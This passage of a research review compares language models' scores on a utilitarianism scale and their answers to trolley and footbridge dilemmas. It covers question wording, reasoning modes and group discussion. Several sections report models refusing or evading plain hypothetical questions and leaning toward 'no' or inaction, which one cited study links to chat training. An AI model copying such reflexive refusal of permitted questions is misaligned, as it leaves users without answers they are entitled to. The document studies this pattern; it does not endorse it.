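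The scale's original instructions label only three of the seven options (1, 4 and 7), and language models can be very sensitive to which options a prompt mentions. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5's answers to a single statement varied significantly with the wording of the instructions. Marraffini and colleagues therefore wrote six versions that list every option. Two use only words, with "strongly disagree" first in one and last in the other. The other four also number the options, with 7 meaning "strongly agree" in two and "strongly disagree" in two. They converted all the answers to run in the same direction and averaged them.

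Averaging across the versions cancels out some response habits. A model that always replied "6" would score 6 on two of the numbered versions and 2 on the other two, for an average of 4. But averaging can't cancel out a habit of agreeing, because the wording of each statement is the same in every version. A model that agreed with every statement would score about 6 on all six versions.

Each model answered each of the nine statements ten times with each of the six versions, giving 540 answers per model. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0.5. They told the models to copy out the statement, reason about it and then answer. They used GPT-3.5 to convert each reply to a number from 1 to 7, or to 0 if the tested model had declined to answer.

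Marraffini and colleagues do not explain whether those zeros entered the averages. If they did, refusals would look like strong disagreement. A model that answered 3 four times and refused once would average 2.4. This would distort the harm scores most if models refused questions about torture more often than questions about charity, as one would expect after safety training.

The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 scores because the model's answers varied too much, reasoning that averaging contradictory answers doesn't reveal a stable preference. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram. The discarded scores had standard deviations of at least 2.28 and the others no more than 1.85, so any cut-off in between would have given the same result.

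A more serious problem is that the standard deviation combines variation between repetitions with variation between statements. Suppose a model fully accepts two of the harm statements and fully rejects the other two every time. Its answers are consistent, but their standard deviation is 3, the highest possible, so the rule would discard them. When the researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, the standard deviations stayed about the same for most models. Much of the variation must therefore come from the statements or the instructions, and some of the discarded scores may have belonged to models with mixed but stable answers.

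### The scores of the 15 models

The table lists the models from highest to lowest on impartial beneficence. The researchers discarded the scores in brackets. For models with two usable scores, the last column applies Kahane and colleagues' split at the midpoint of 4.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | Midpoint group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 | "Impartial" |
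| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | (3.89) | |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 | "Impartial" |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 | "Impartial" |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | (2.69) | |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 | "Impartial" |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 | "Impartial" |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | (2.80) | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 | "Impartial" |
| Falcon 40B | (4.27) | (2.91) | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 | "Impartial" |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 | "Impartial", by 0.01 |
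| *Lay people* | *3.65* | *3.31* | |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 | "Deontologist" |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 | "Deontologist" |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 | "Deontologist" |

Nine of the 15 models scored significantly below the lay average on instrumental harm. Mistral 7B did not differ significantly from it, Yi 6B scored above it, and the researchers discarded the other four models' scores. Statistical significance is easy to reach here because each model's 240 answers came from only four statements, and repeating a statement sixty times does not show how the model would respond to others. The size of the differences is more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus were only about a fifth of a standard deviation below the lay average, while the other seven were 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations below it.

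Those seven models all scored below 2.5. Average human scores on the harm subscale range from 3.19 in the French sample to about 4.4 among Americans whom Capraro's group had told to rely on reason. Many models of this period therefore disagreed with the harm statements more than people do, whichever human sample we use for comparison.

The beneficence finding depends much more on which human sample the models are compared with. Ten models scored significantly above the American lay average of 3.65. But the average was 3.88 in the large Latin American survey by Navajas and colleagues and 4.10 in the French sample, and Capraro's American groups averaged between 4.02 and 4.36. Mixtral's 4.21 is within this human range, and Claude 3 Haiku's 4.43 is just above it. That leaves eight models with clearly high scores. Six of them are open models with 34 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are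 a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size).

Four models do not fit the headline finding. GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as lay people on impartial beneficence, Llama 3 70B did not score significantly higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored significantly lower.

### Placing the models in Kahane's groups

Gemini 1.0 Pro fits the usual summary most clearly. It scored 5.82 on impartial beneficence, well above the midpoint, and 1.65 on instrumental harm, well below it, so it counts as an "impartial". GPT-4 (3.64 and 2.04) and Claude 3 Opus (3.13 and 2.97) scored below the midpoint on both subscales, which puts them among the "deontologists". The next table compares the 282 lay people with the 11 models that have two usable scores.

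| Group | Models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| "Impartials" (high beneficence, low harm) | 8 | 67 (24%) |
| "Deontologists" (low on both) | 3 | 118 (42%) |
| "Utilitarians" (high on both) | 0 | 50 (18%) |
| "Instrumentalists" (low beneficence, high harm) | 0 | 47 (17%) |

None of these placements changes when the temperature is zero, though Llama 3 70B remains very close to the line.

"Impartial but averse to harm" describes most of the models, but not the strongest model tested from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, these three disagreed with both sets of statements. Like the answers of lay people who did the same, theirs show apparent deontology at most, and their low beneficence scores need not reflect partiality. Claude 3 Opus's scores are close to the American average but slightly lower on both sets. GPT-4's are also close to that average, except that they show a stronger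 objection to harm.

Marraffini and colleagues instead argue that high beneficence scores combined with low harm scores match neither lay people nor any established moral theory, and call the combination an "artificial morality". But they compare the models with the lay average, and about a quarter of the lay people fall into the "impartial" group themselves. Their comparison with moral theories relies on average scores for groups of philosophers, some of them very small. If Mihailov is right, a Kantian could hold this combination of views.

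This combination of views is quite ordinary, but some of the models' answers expressed an unusually strong version of it. Six models scored above 5 on impartial beneficence, whereas only 16% of lay people scored 5 or more.

### Why larger models scored lower

Marraffini and colleagues found that larger models endorsed impartial beneficence less. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models by the same developer, since these are more likely to share training methods. The study has six such pairs: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, the two Yi models, the two Falcon models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Haiku and Opus. In every pair, the larger or more capable model scored 0.7 to 1.6 points lower on impartial beneficence. It also scored lower on instrumental harm in every pair except Claude's. Some of these comparisons use discarded scores.

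The researchers conclude that larger models resemble lay people more closely. That is true of impartial beneficence, on which the smaller models scored far above the human average. On instrumental harm, however, the larger model was further from the human average in four of the six pairs. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 0.28 points below lay people, and GPT-4 scored 1.27 points below.

A simpler description is that larger models agreed less with both kinds of statement. If small models tend to agree with any statement, both of their scores will be too high, and both will fall as this tendency weakens. The six sets of instructions could not have removed the tendency. It cannot be the whole explanation, because even small models disagreed with most of the harm statements. Larger models may also be more sensitive to the difference between a good act and a required one. If so, a small model might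 agree with a statement about losing a leg to save a life because the act sounds noble, while a larger one might disagree because the statement makes it a duty. Researchers could test this by asking separately whether each sacrifice is admirable and whether it is obligatory.

### The 90 added statements

The scale has only nine statements, so one odd item could distort a subscale. Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 110 more, using the scale's own items as examples. Three experts in utilitarianism rated the new statements from 1 to 5 and commented on them. After corrections, 90 remained, 40 about harm and 50 about beneficence. One is that it is right to cause people extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions, and another is that we have a duty to share our food equally with a stranger in a survival situation. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues later noted in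 *MAEBE* (2025) that the set contains two pairs of identical statements, so only 88 are distinct.

Nine models answered both the original statements and the new ones. Marraffini and colleagues report that they could rule out a difference of more than one point between the two averages for every model. Their figures contradict this for Falcon 7B, whose harm score rose from 3.89 to 4.69, and the test could not rule out a larger difference (p = .14). One point is also a wide margin when lay people's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2. But the other 17 averages were reassuringly close, moving by 0.63 or less.

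All nine models in the check were open, so it left out GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, the three models that scored low on both subscales. It therefore can't show whether their beneficence scores would stay low on a broader set of statements. Llama 3 70B, which had a borderline score of 4.01, rose to 4.48 on the new statements, so a borderline model's placement can easily depend on which statements the researchers use.

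Marraffini and colleagues acknowledge that no human sample had answered the new statements either. The 90 statements are useful for comparing models with one another, but they can't show whether a model scores higher or lower than people do.

### Runs on newer models

Few researchers have repeated the scale or the benchmark on newer models. Erisken and colleagues mainly wanted to study groups of models, but they first gave the benchmark's statements to six models separately: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered every statement 12 times and gave a one-sentence reason. The results broadly matched the earlier ones, with lower scores on harm and higher scores on beneficence.

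Erisken and colleagues departed from the benchmark's procedure in two ways. They used one set of instructions instead of six, and they told every model that it belonged to a group of agents, even when it was answering alone, to allow a fair comparison with real groups. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive. The results therefore do not settle whether the low beneficence scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were typical of stronger models.

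*Do No Harm*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports results for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B on both the original nine statements and the 90 added ones. Both models scored between about 2 and 3 on instrumental harm, well below people in many countries and similar to Llama 3 70B's 2.02. Unlike in the benchmark, the models could not reason before answering, and the researchers calculated each score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. Llama 3 70B did reason first and scored about as low, so the low harm scores do not seem to depend on whether a model reasons first.

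The remaining studies have other purposes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) includes the scale among its measures but studies what happens when models discuss moral questions in groups. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave much newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a set of benchmarks that included one on utilitarian inclinations. They used the answers to calculate how similar pairs of models were, so that they could study whether similar models cooperate in games.

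Other recent work uses different tests. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) returns to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark that measures whether models carry out requests that would violate a deontological principle. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of them, while Grok 4.2 was the most willing of the leading models to carry out ethically charged requests. Refusing to break a rule for a user is quite different from disagreeing with a statement about collateral damage, and such a benchmark does not measure impartial beneficence. None of these studies gives both subscale scores for a leading model of 2026, so applying the 2024 pattern to current systems would be a guess.

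### What happens when the statements are reversed

The benchmark reversed the answer options but never the statements. Erisken and colleagues rewrote each statement to favour the opposite choice and also reversed the numbers, so that a high score still meant more support for harm or for beneficence. A model with a stable view should get roughly the same score on both versions.

For most of the six models, harm scores shifted by a large amount and sometimes crossed the neutral point of 4, while beneficence scores usually changed less. Llama 3.1 8B instead had a stable harm score and a large change in beneficence. *Do No Harm* reports that Llama 70B's answers to most of the harm statements also changed, from low to high support for harm.

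Erisken and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible. A model trained to object to harm may react mainly to whichever harm the statement mentions first. The original statement about the painkiller begins with causing people extreme pain, and the reversed version begins with letting millions go on suffering. A model that objects to both statements will seem to reject instrumental harm in the first case and accept it in the second.

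Some of the shift may also come from how the researchers rewrote the statements. In the reversed version of the statement about sharing food, we have a duty to put our own food supply first. Many people would say that neither sharing nor keeping the food is a duty. Someone with this view who answers "disagree" both times would score 2 on the original statement and 6 on the reversed one, and would look inconsistent even though their view had not changed.

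An example in *Do No Harm* avoids this problem. The original statement is that it is permissible to manipulate and humiliate someone to stop them harming countless innocent people. The reversed statement is that it is morally necessary to risk the harm rather than do this. If doing this is not permissible, refraining is required, so a model that firmly rejects both statements contradicts itself. Analyzing only pairs like this one would show how much of the shift is real inconsistency.

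Under either explanation, a low instrumental harm score means less than it appears to. The original statements describe harming someone as right, necessary or permissible, and a model can disagree with all of them without holding that the larger number should be left to suffer or die. Similarly, Delphi labeled it wrong to torture the innocent person without labeling it right to let the bomb go off. The low scores are good evidence that many models rejected statements endorsing harm, but much weaker evidence about what those models would choose in a sacrificial dilemma, where the choice is between harming one person and letting more people suffer or die.

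## Dilemma experiments on language models: wording, refusals, type of harm and reasoning

Researchers have now given language models sacrificial dilemmas tens of thousands of times, which tests directly what the questionnaires could not. The answers depend heavily on the wording. The same model can give a deontological answer to one prompt and a utilitarian answer to another about the same trolley dilemma. Answers to the footbridge case vary less, and at least one model rejected the push under every wording that researchers tried.

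### A "utilitarian turn" in ChatGPT

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Greene had linked deliberation in people to pro-sacrifice answers, and the researchers wanted to know whether training a model to reason has a similar effect. They sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times. In the prompt, they named the case without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and requested a yes or no and the number of deaths.

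| Case | Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues called the difference a "utilitarian turn". They wondered whether counting lives is easier than applying rights for models that are better at logic, or whether the developers' moral views had influenced the models. They also thought that GPT-4o's divided answers on the switch case resembled those of people. But more than 80% of people in the large surveys accepted throwing the switch, so o1-mini's 99% acceptance rate is much closer to ordinary opinion than GPT-4o's 42%.

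The footbridge result is more surprising, since o1-mini answered yes twice as often as no. It also refused to answer a third of the time, probably because of restrictions on violent content. Excluding the refusals raises its yes rate to 60%, assuming the refusals were not selective. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only one wording, and they called for a much larger research programme.

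### Four wordings of the same two cases

Himmelreich responded to that call by testing four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then. He first repeated the original prompts 1,000 times per model, then collected 100 answers for each combination of model, case and wording. The second wording only changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". The third described the scene instead of naming the case, and the fourth named the case but asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

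| Case | Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch | o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch | o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge | o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

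On the original switch prompt, GPT-4o accepted the sacrifice in 14 of 100 replies and rejected it in 17. It refused outright to answer in 21 and discussed the dilemma without choosing in the other 48. Counting every reply except yes as a rejection would make GPT-4o look strongly deontological, with a rejection rate of 86%, but 69 of those 86 replies contained no moral judgment. GPT-4o also accepted the sacrifice every time when the prompt described the scene, and 99 times when the question was about permissibility. A principle against killing the one person should have applied to those versions too.

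Refusals do not explain the footbridge result, because under every wording GPT-4o said no to at least 97 of 100 requests and refused at most two.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals on the switch dilemma to the advisory form of the question, since a model may treat "Should I...?" as a request for advice about killing someone. But the described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o never refused it, so the advisory form alone can't explain the refusals. As printed, both versions that removed the refusals also left out the request for the number of deaths, which may have made a difference.

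Refusals also don't explain the 17 times that GPT-4o said no. Among the replies that made a choice, 14 out of 31 (45%) were yes, still far from 100%. Results from two other wordings suggest that this is partly because GPT-4o seems to have leaned towards the word "no", whichever action it stood for. Asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o nearly always chose, saying no 59 times and yes 38 times. Himmelreich also asked whether he should *not* pull the lever, so that "no" meant pulling it. GPT-4o then chose pulling 55 times and leaving the lever alone only once, with no clear answer in the other 44 replies.

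For the reasoning models, refusals distort the footbridge figures instead. o3-mini refused the original footbridge prompt 86 times in 100. When the prompt described the scene, it never refused and said yes 71 times. Its 2% on the original prompt is therefore no better a measure of its moral judgment than GPT-4o's 14% on the switch. o3 rarely said yes to either the original prompt or the permissibility question, but for different reasons. It said yes to the original prompt 5 times, largely because it refused 55 times. It said yes to the permissibility question 9 times, but it refused only 3 times and said no 88 times, which is a clear rejection.

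"Should I push the person off the bridge?" sounds like a threat if taken literally, so a model has some reason to refuse to answer it. Himmelreich found 28 replies in Pfeffer and colleagues' data in which o1-mini directed the user to mental health services, apparently treating the footbridge question as a real crisis.

"Permissible", like "acceptable" in the human studies, is a weaker word than "should", although Himmelreich treats the four wordings as different ways of asking the same thing. GPT-4o-mini might therefore be consistent in endorsing pushing in 92% of replies to the permissibility question and 0% of replies to the described "Should I" question. However, o3 said the user should push in 43% of replies to the described version but called pushing permissible in only 9% of replies to the named version, although anything we should do must also be permissible. Some of that gap may come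 from the difference between naming and describing the case.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models were highly sensitive even to trivial changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Himmelreich found no utilitarian turn in the switch case. All four models, reasoning or not, accepted the sacrifice when he described the case or asked about permissibility. GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, accepted it 100% of the time even on the original prompt, but it also said yes 91% of the time when yes meant *not* pulling the lever, so the 100% figure needs some caution. On the described footbridge case, the two reasoning models said yes 71% and 43% of the time, and the other two never did. The footbridge result partly supports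 Pfeffer and colleagues, but the models also differ in size, age and training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich sent the original switch prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on 5 March and 14 March 2026, and the yes rate fell from 30% to 14%. The rate had stayed within half a percentage point throughout the first session, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or another part of the system around the model, which can alter the replies without changing the version number.

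The change looks less like a moral shift when we separate the replies that made a choice.

| Data | Yes, as a share of all replies | Replies that made a choice | Yes, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 42% | 72% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, 5 March | 30% | 51% | 59% |
| Himmelreich, 14 March | 14% | 31% | 45% |

Between the first two rows, the yes rate fell by 11 points, but the balance between yes and no answers hardly changed. The 45% in the last row is based on only 31 replies, so its difference from 59% could easily be chance. The clear change was in how often GPT-4o answered the question. The model would have seemed to become steadily more deontological to a researcher who tracked only the overall yes rate.

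### Turning reasoning on and off in one model

A better test of reasoning is to compare the same model with extended reasoning on and off, which several developers let users do. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, did this with five models on 100 moral scenarios. Fifteen were trolley problems and similar cases, including the footbridge and the transplant surgeon. The others covered subjects such as loyalty, harmless taboos and predictive policing. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose a label for their own reasoning from a list that included "utilitarian" and "deontological".

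| Model | Average length of reasoning, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Verdicts that changed | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed a verdict. Claude and Gemini each changed one verdict out of 100, so each changed its answer on at most one trolley-type case. Some of the changes in the table are probably noise, because the models' answers also varied within a single mode. Across the three repetitions, the verdict varied on up to 7 scenarios and the label on 4 to 22.

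The result for Claude, however, is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. Gemini's "instant" mode set reasoning to the minimum but did not turn it off entirely. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts, so longer reasoning might have a larger effect. But those changes cover all 100 scenarios and could have gone in either direction, so they are not evidence of a move towards sacrifice.

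The labels that models gave their answers don't show a general turn to utilitarianism either. With reasoning on, DeepSeek called its answers utilitarian slightly more often (48%, up from 43%). GPT-5.5 used both "utilitarian" and "deontological" more often, and the other three models hardly changed. The labels are also poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. GPT-5.5 labelled its approval of the switch utilitarian, but explained it partly by saying that the worker on the side track was not being used as a means. That consideration comes from the doctrine of double effect and is irrelevant to a utilitarian.

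Some evidence also suggests that reasoning makes models less generous. Shirado (2025) reports that models without explicit reasoning, such as GPT-4o, cooperate at high rates in experiments where individual and group interests conflict, and that cooperation falls when models reason first. Groups that included the reasoning model o1 had smaller collective gains. Cooperating in a game differs from impartial beneficence, but a model that became more utilitarian in Kahane's full sense should not become less willing to contribute to a common good. If reasoning does make some models more willing to push the man, that would be a change only in their acceptance of instrumental harm.

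### When saving the five requires pushing someone

The footbridge and switch dilemmas involve different kinds of harm. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters when a model has explicit instructions. CORDA is a benchmark of 90 dilemmas, including trolley cases, medical emergencies and overcrowded lifeboats. Ten small and medium-sized models answered each dilemma first without guidance and then with a ranked list of moral rules to follow. The Utility list ranked minimizing harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another list ranked a ban on direct physical harm above minimizing total harm.

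All ten models threw the switch in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone, nine of the ten chose inaction more than half the time, even under the Utility rules, which clearly require the push. They followed those rules even less often when doing so meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs.

Singh and colleagues counted refusals as inaction, but this doesn't explain the pattern for nine of the ten models, which refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which refused 19% of prompts overall and 29% of the medical cases. A general preference for inaction doesn't explain the pattern either, because the same models chose to act when the act was throwing a switch, so something about the push itself must have affected their answers.

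It is less clear what that was. Pushing the man involves physical contact, but it also uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, and the benchmark's main comparison changes both together. The models may also have learned the usual human verdict on this famous case. Singh and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to avoid any output resembling harm. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so they could not compare answers from before and after that training.

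Some failures to follow the rules had nothing to do with an aversion to harm. In a story about a burning high-rise, Command-R 7B had to put human safety above that of robots. It chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, with the explanation that this "prioritises human life over robot destruction". A model that makes this mistake may also fail to work out what the Utility rules require on the footbridge. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

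The paper also claims that nine of the ten models have a "deontological default", which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. Singh and colleagues scored each model's unguided answers against each list of rules and found that nine models fitted best with the list headed by the ban on direct harm. But that list is easier to satisfy. Suppose a model throws the switch in nine runs out of ten and earns 0.9 for minimizing harm. Throwing a switch involves no direct physical harm, so the model also earns the full 1.0 for respecting the ban. If the ban counts twice as much as the second rule, the scores are:

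harm minimization only: 0.9

ban on direct harm first: (2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.9) / 3 = 0.97

The model fits the "deontological" list better, although it sacrificed the one person nearly every time. Singh and colleagues themselves warn that scores on different lists are not comparable. The contrast between the switch and the push doesn't depend on these scores and is much better evidence that the models treat direct harm differently.

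### Letting the model answer freely

Forcing a model to pick an action can hide indecision. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the ten models that threw the switch more than 90% of the time in CORDA. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) let the same model answer 31 versions of the trolley problem in its own words. It recommended saving the five in 19 replies and doing nothing in one. In the other 11, including its reply to the standard lever case, it gave no definite recommendation.

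In 15 of the versions, only the method of diverting the trolley changed. The model never recommended against intervening in these, even when the method involved deceiving the driver, bribing a bystander or triggering a hypnotic suggestion. Many deontologists would object to lying or manipulation as well as killing, so these replies show little sign of a general concern with deontological rules.

The other 16 versions kept the lever and changed who the people were. The model avoided choosing more often in these, making no choice in seven, including both versions about family members and both about religion. It clearly rejected pulling the lever only once, when doing so would kill a homeless person to save five wealthy people. When the roles were reversed, it recommended pulling the lever. A rule against killing would also forbid killing the wealthy person, so if the difference is real, the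 model was responding to who the victim was. But Dasdan and colleagues kept only one reply per version, so any single result could be chance.

They also recorded which of the model's internal units were most active. In the trolley cases, some units with ethics-related descriptions ranked near the top. The researchers did not alter those units' activity, so they could not tell whether it influenced the answers.

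### A preference for inaction and for "no"

A model that simply favors inaction will look deontological in most sacrificial dilemmas. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favor inaction more strongly than people do. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective-action problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans from a representative sample. The dilemmas were more realistic than trolley cases and included whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to expose wrongdoing at work.

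Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Under the CNI model, inaction when no rule is at stake would count as a general preference for inaction rather than sensitivity to norms.

The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what it meant. Cheung and colleagues took everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked about both doing something and not doing it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* puts the bias at between 9.8% and 33.7% for the four models, against 4.6 percentage points for people. This fits Himmelreich's study, where GPT-4o moved towards pulling the lever once "no" meant pulling it.

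In the collective-action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people. For example, they more often favoured saving water in a drought or giving to people in greater need. But their altruism also depended heavily on which option counted as doing nothing. One problem was whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, but only about half the time when it meant taking action. People chose it about half the time in both versions.

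The models' preference for inaction can't account for all of their altruism. If they had been only as altruistic as people but preferred inaction, their rate of altruistic answers should have fallen well below 50% when helping required action. Averaging the two versions cancels out the preference for inaction and gives about 75% for the models and 50% for people, so the models still seem more altruistic. But advising someone to stay in a worthy job is much less demanding than the duties in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

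Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only its initial training on text, one further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version was strongly biased toward inaction and toward answering "no". Because Centaur also had extra training, the biases probably come from something specific to chatbot training, such as rewarding replies that users and developers like, since a cautious "no" may sound more responsible to them.

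This is the most direct evidence in these studies that training for chat can make a model appear deontological. However, it comes from one family of models and concerns realistic dilemmas and everyday conflicts. None of the studies compared the same three versions on the footbridge dilemma, so safety training remains only a likely explanation for the aversion to pushing.

### Telling the causes apart

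When a model is asked whether to push the man, answering "no" rejects the sacrifice, but it also favors inaction, avoids physical violence and uses the word "no". The experiments suggest four causes of apparent deontology, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | How to check for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Report refusals and evasive replies separately from "no" | GPT-4o on the original switch prompt: 69 of 100 replies made no choice |
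| Question wording | Describe the case, reverse the question, and ask about both "should" and "permissible" | GPT-4o-mini on the footbridge: 0% yes when described, 92% on permissibility |
| Preference for inaction | Add cases in which following the moral rule requires action | Four models that favoured inaction whether or not acting broke a rule |
| Aversion to direct physical harm | Keep the number of deaths the same and change how the person dies | CORDA: all ten models threw the switch, but nine mostly would not push |

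Changing the wording of a prompt is a better remedy for refusals than changing the scoring. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini's yes rate is 2% if refusals are counted as rejections and 14% if they are excluded, but it rose to 71% once the prompt described the scene. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes another approach, in which the model is asked again to choose from the available options. This produces a complete set of answers, but the pressure to choose may affect them.

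GPT-4o's 0% acceptance rate on the footbridge probably reflects an aversion to the way the man dies, since the four checks rule out most of the alternatives. The model almost never refused to answer, and it said no under all four wordings. It has preferences for inaction and for "no", but it still chose to pull the lever every time in the described switch case, which also asks for a "yes" and an action. Those preferences might make a doubtful case look like a rejection, but they are unlikely to turn 100% acceptance into 0% by themselves.

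A model's aversion to pushing the man off the footbridge could reflect a moral constraint, a trained reluctance to endorse violence, or recall of how people usually answer a famous puzzle. Hauser and colleagues' two switch cases would help distinguish these explanations, because nobody touches the victim in either case and only one uses his death as a means. A model that rejected only the case that uses his death as a means would be responding to a distinction that deontologists care about. If it accepted both cases but still refused to push, physical contact or the familiar footbridge story would be the more likely explanation.

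## Experiments that shift a model's answers: group discussion, steering and assigned moral views

If instrumental harm and impartial beneficence are separate in a language model, it should be possible to change its answers about one without changing its answers about the other. Capraro and colleagues did this with people by telling them to rely on reason or on emotion, which made a clear difference only to their harm scores. A single set of scores is weaker evidence. Marraffini and colleagues found that most models favour beneficence and reject harm, but we can't tell from this whether the two attitudes are connected. If an intervention raises both scores, the model may have become more utilitarian in general, or just more willing to agree with statements. Neither would fully explain scores that move in opposite directions or by very different amounts.

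Researchers have let copies of a model discuss moral questions, altered a model's internal activity, and told models which moral views they hold. The two halves of utilitarian commitment seem to vary separately in some models, though the evidence is less consistent than the published summaries suggest.

### Copies of a model in discussion

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, and the reasoning models Qwen3 32B and QwQ. A model working alone wrote an argument about each dilemma and rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus, and then each copy rated the act privately.

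Models were more accepting of the sacrifice in groups than alone when the dilemma was personal, such as the footbridge. The estimated effect was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as large in a group (e^0.594). A model that rated an act above some level 25% of the time when alone would do so about 38% of the time in a group. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, did not change significantly. Pairs and triads had similar effects overall, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads.

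Most of the models gave fairly low ratings when answering alone. On the personal dilemmas, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.66 and QwQ, the most accepting model, averaged 3.56, both below the neutral point of 4. A group's rating can therefore rise noticeably and still mean that the act is wrong.

In the published example, two agents discuss a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, or on both if the parent refuses to choose. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2 and the second rates it at 3. The ratings then rise to 4, 5 and finally 6, and one agent gives a 7 in private. Neither agent argues for a lower rating. Each praises and restates the other's points, so the rise looks more like mutual encouragement than a fresh weighing of the lives at stake.

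One example can't establish that the partner matters, but later experiments also suggest it does. According to the conference poster for *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, pairs of identical models became more accepting of harm (0.29), while pairs of different models became less accepting (−0.30). When the researchers assigned moral outlooks to the agents, two deontological agents moved towards accepting the sacrifice, whereas a deontological agent paired with a utilitarian one moved away from it. The researchers suggest mixing outlooks to undo the shift towards accepting harm.

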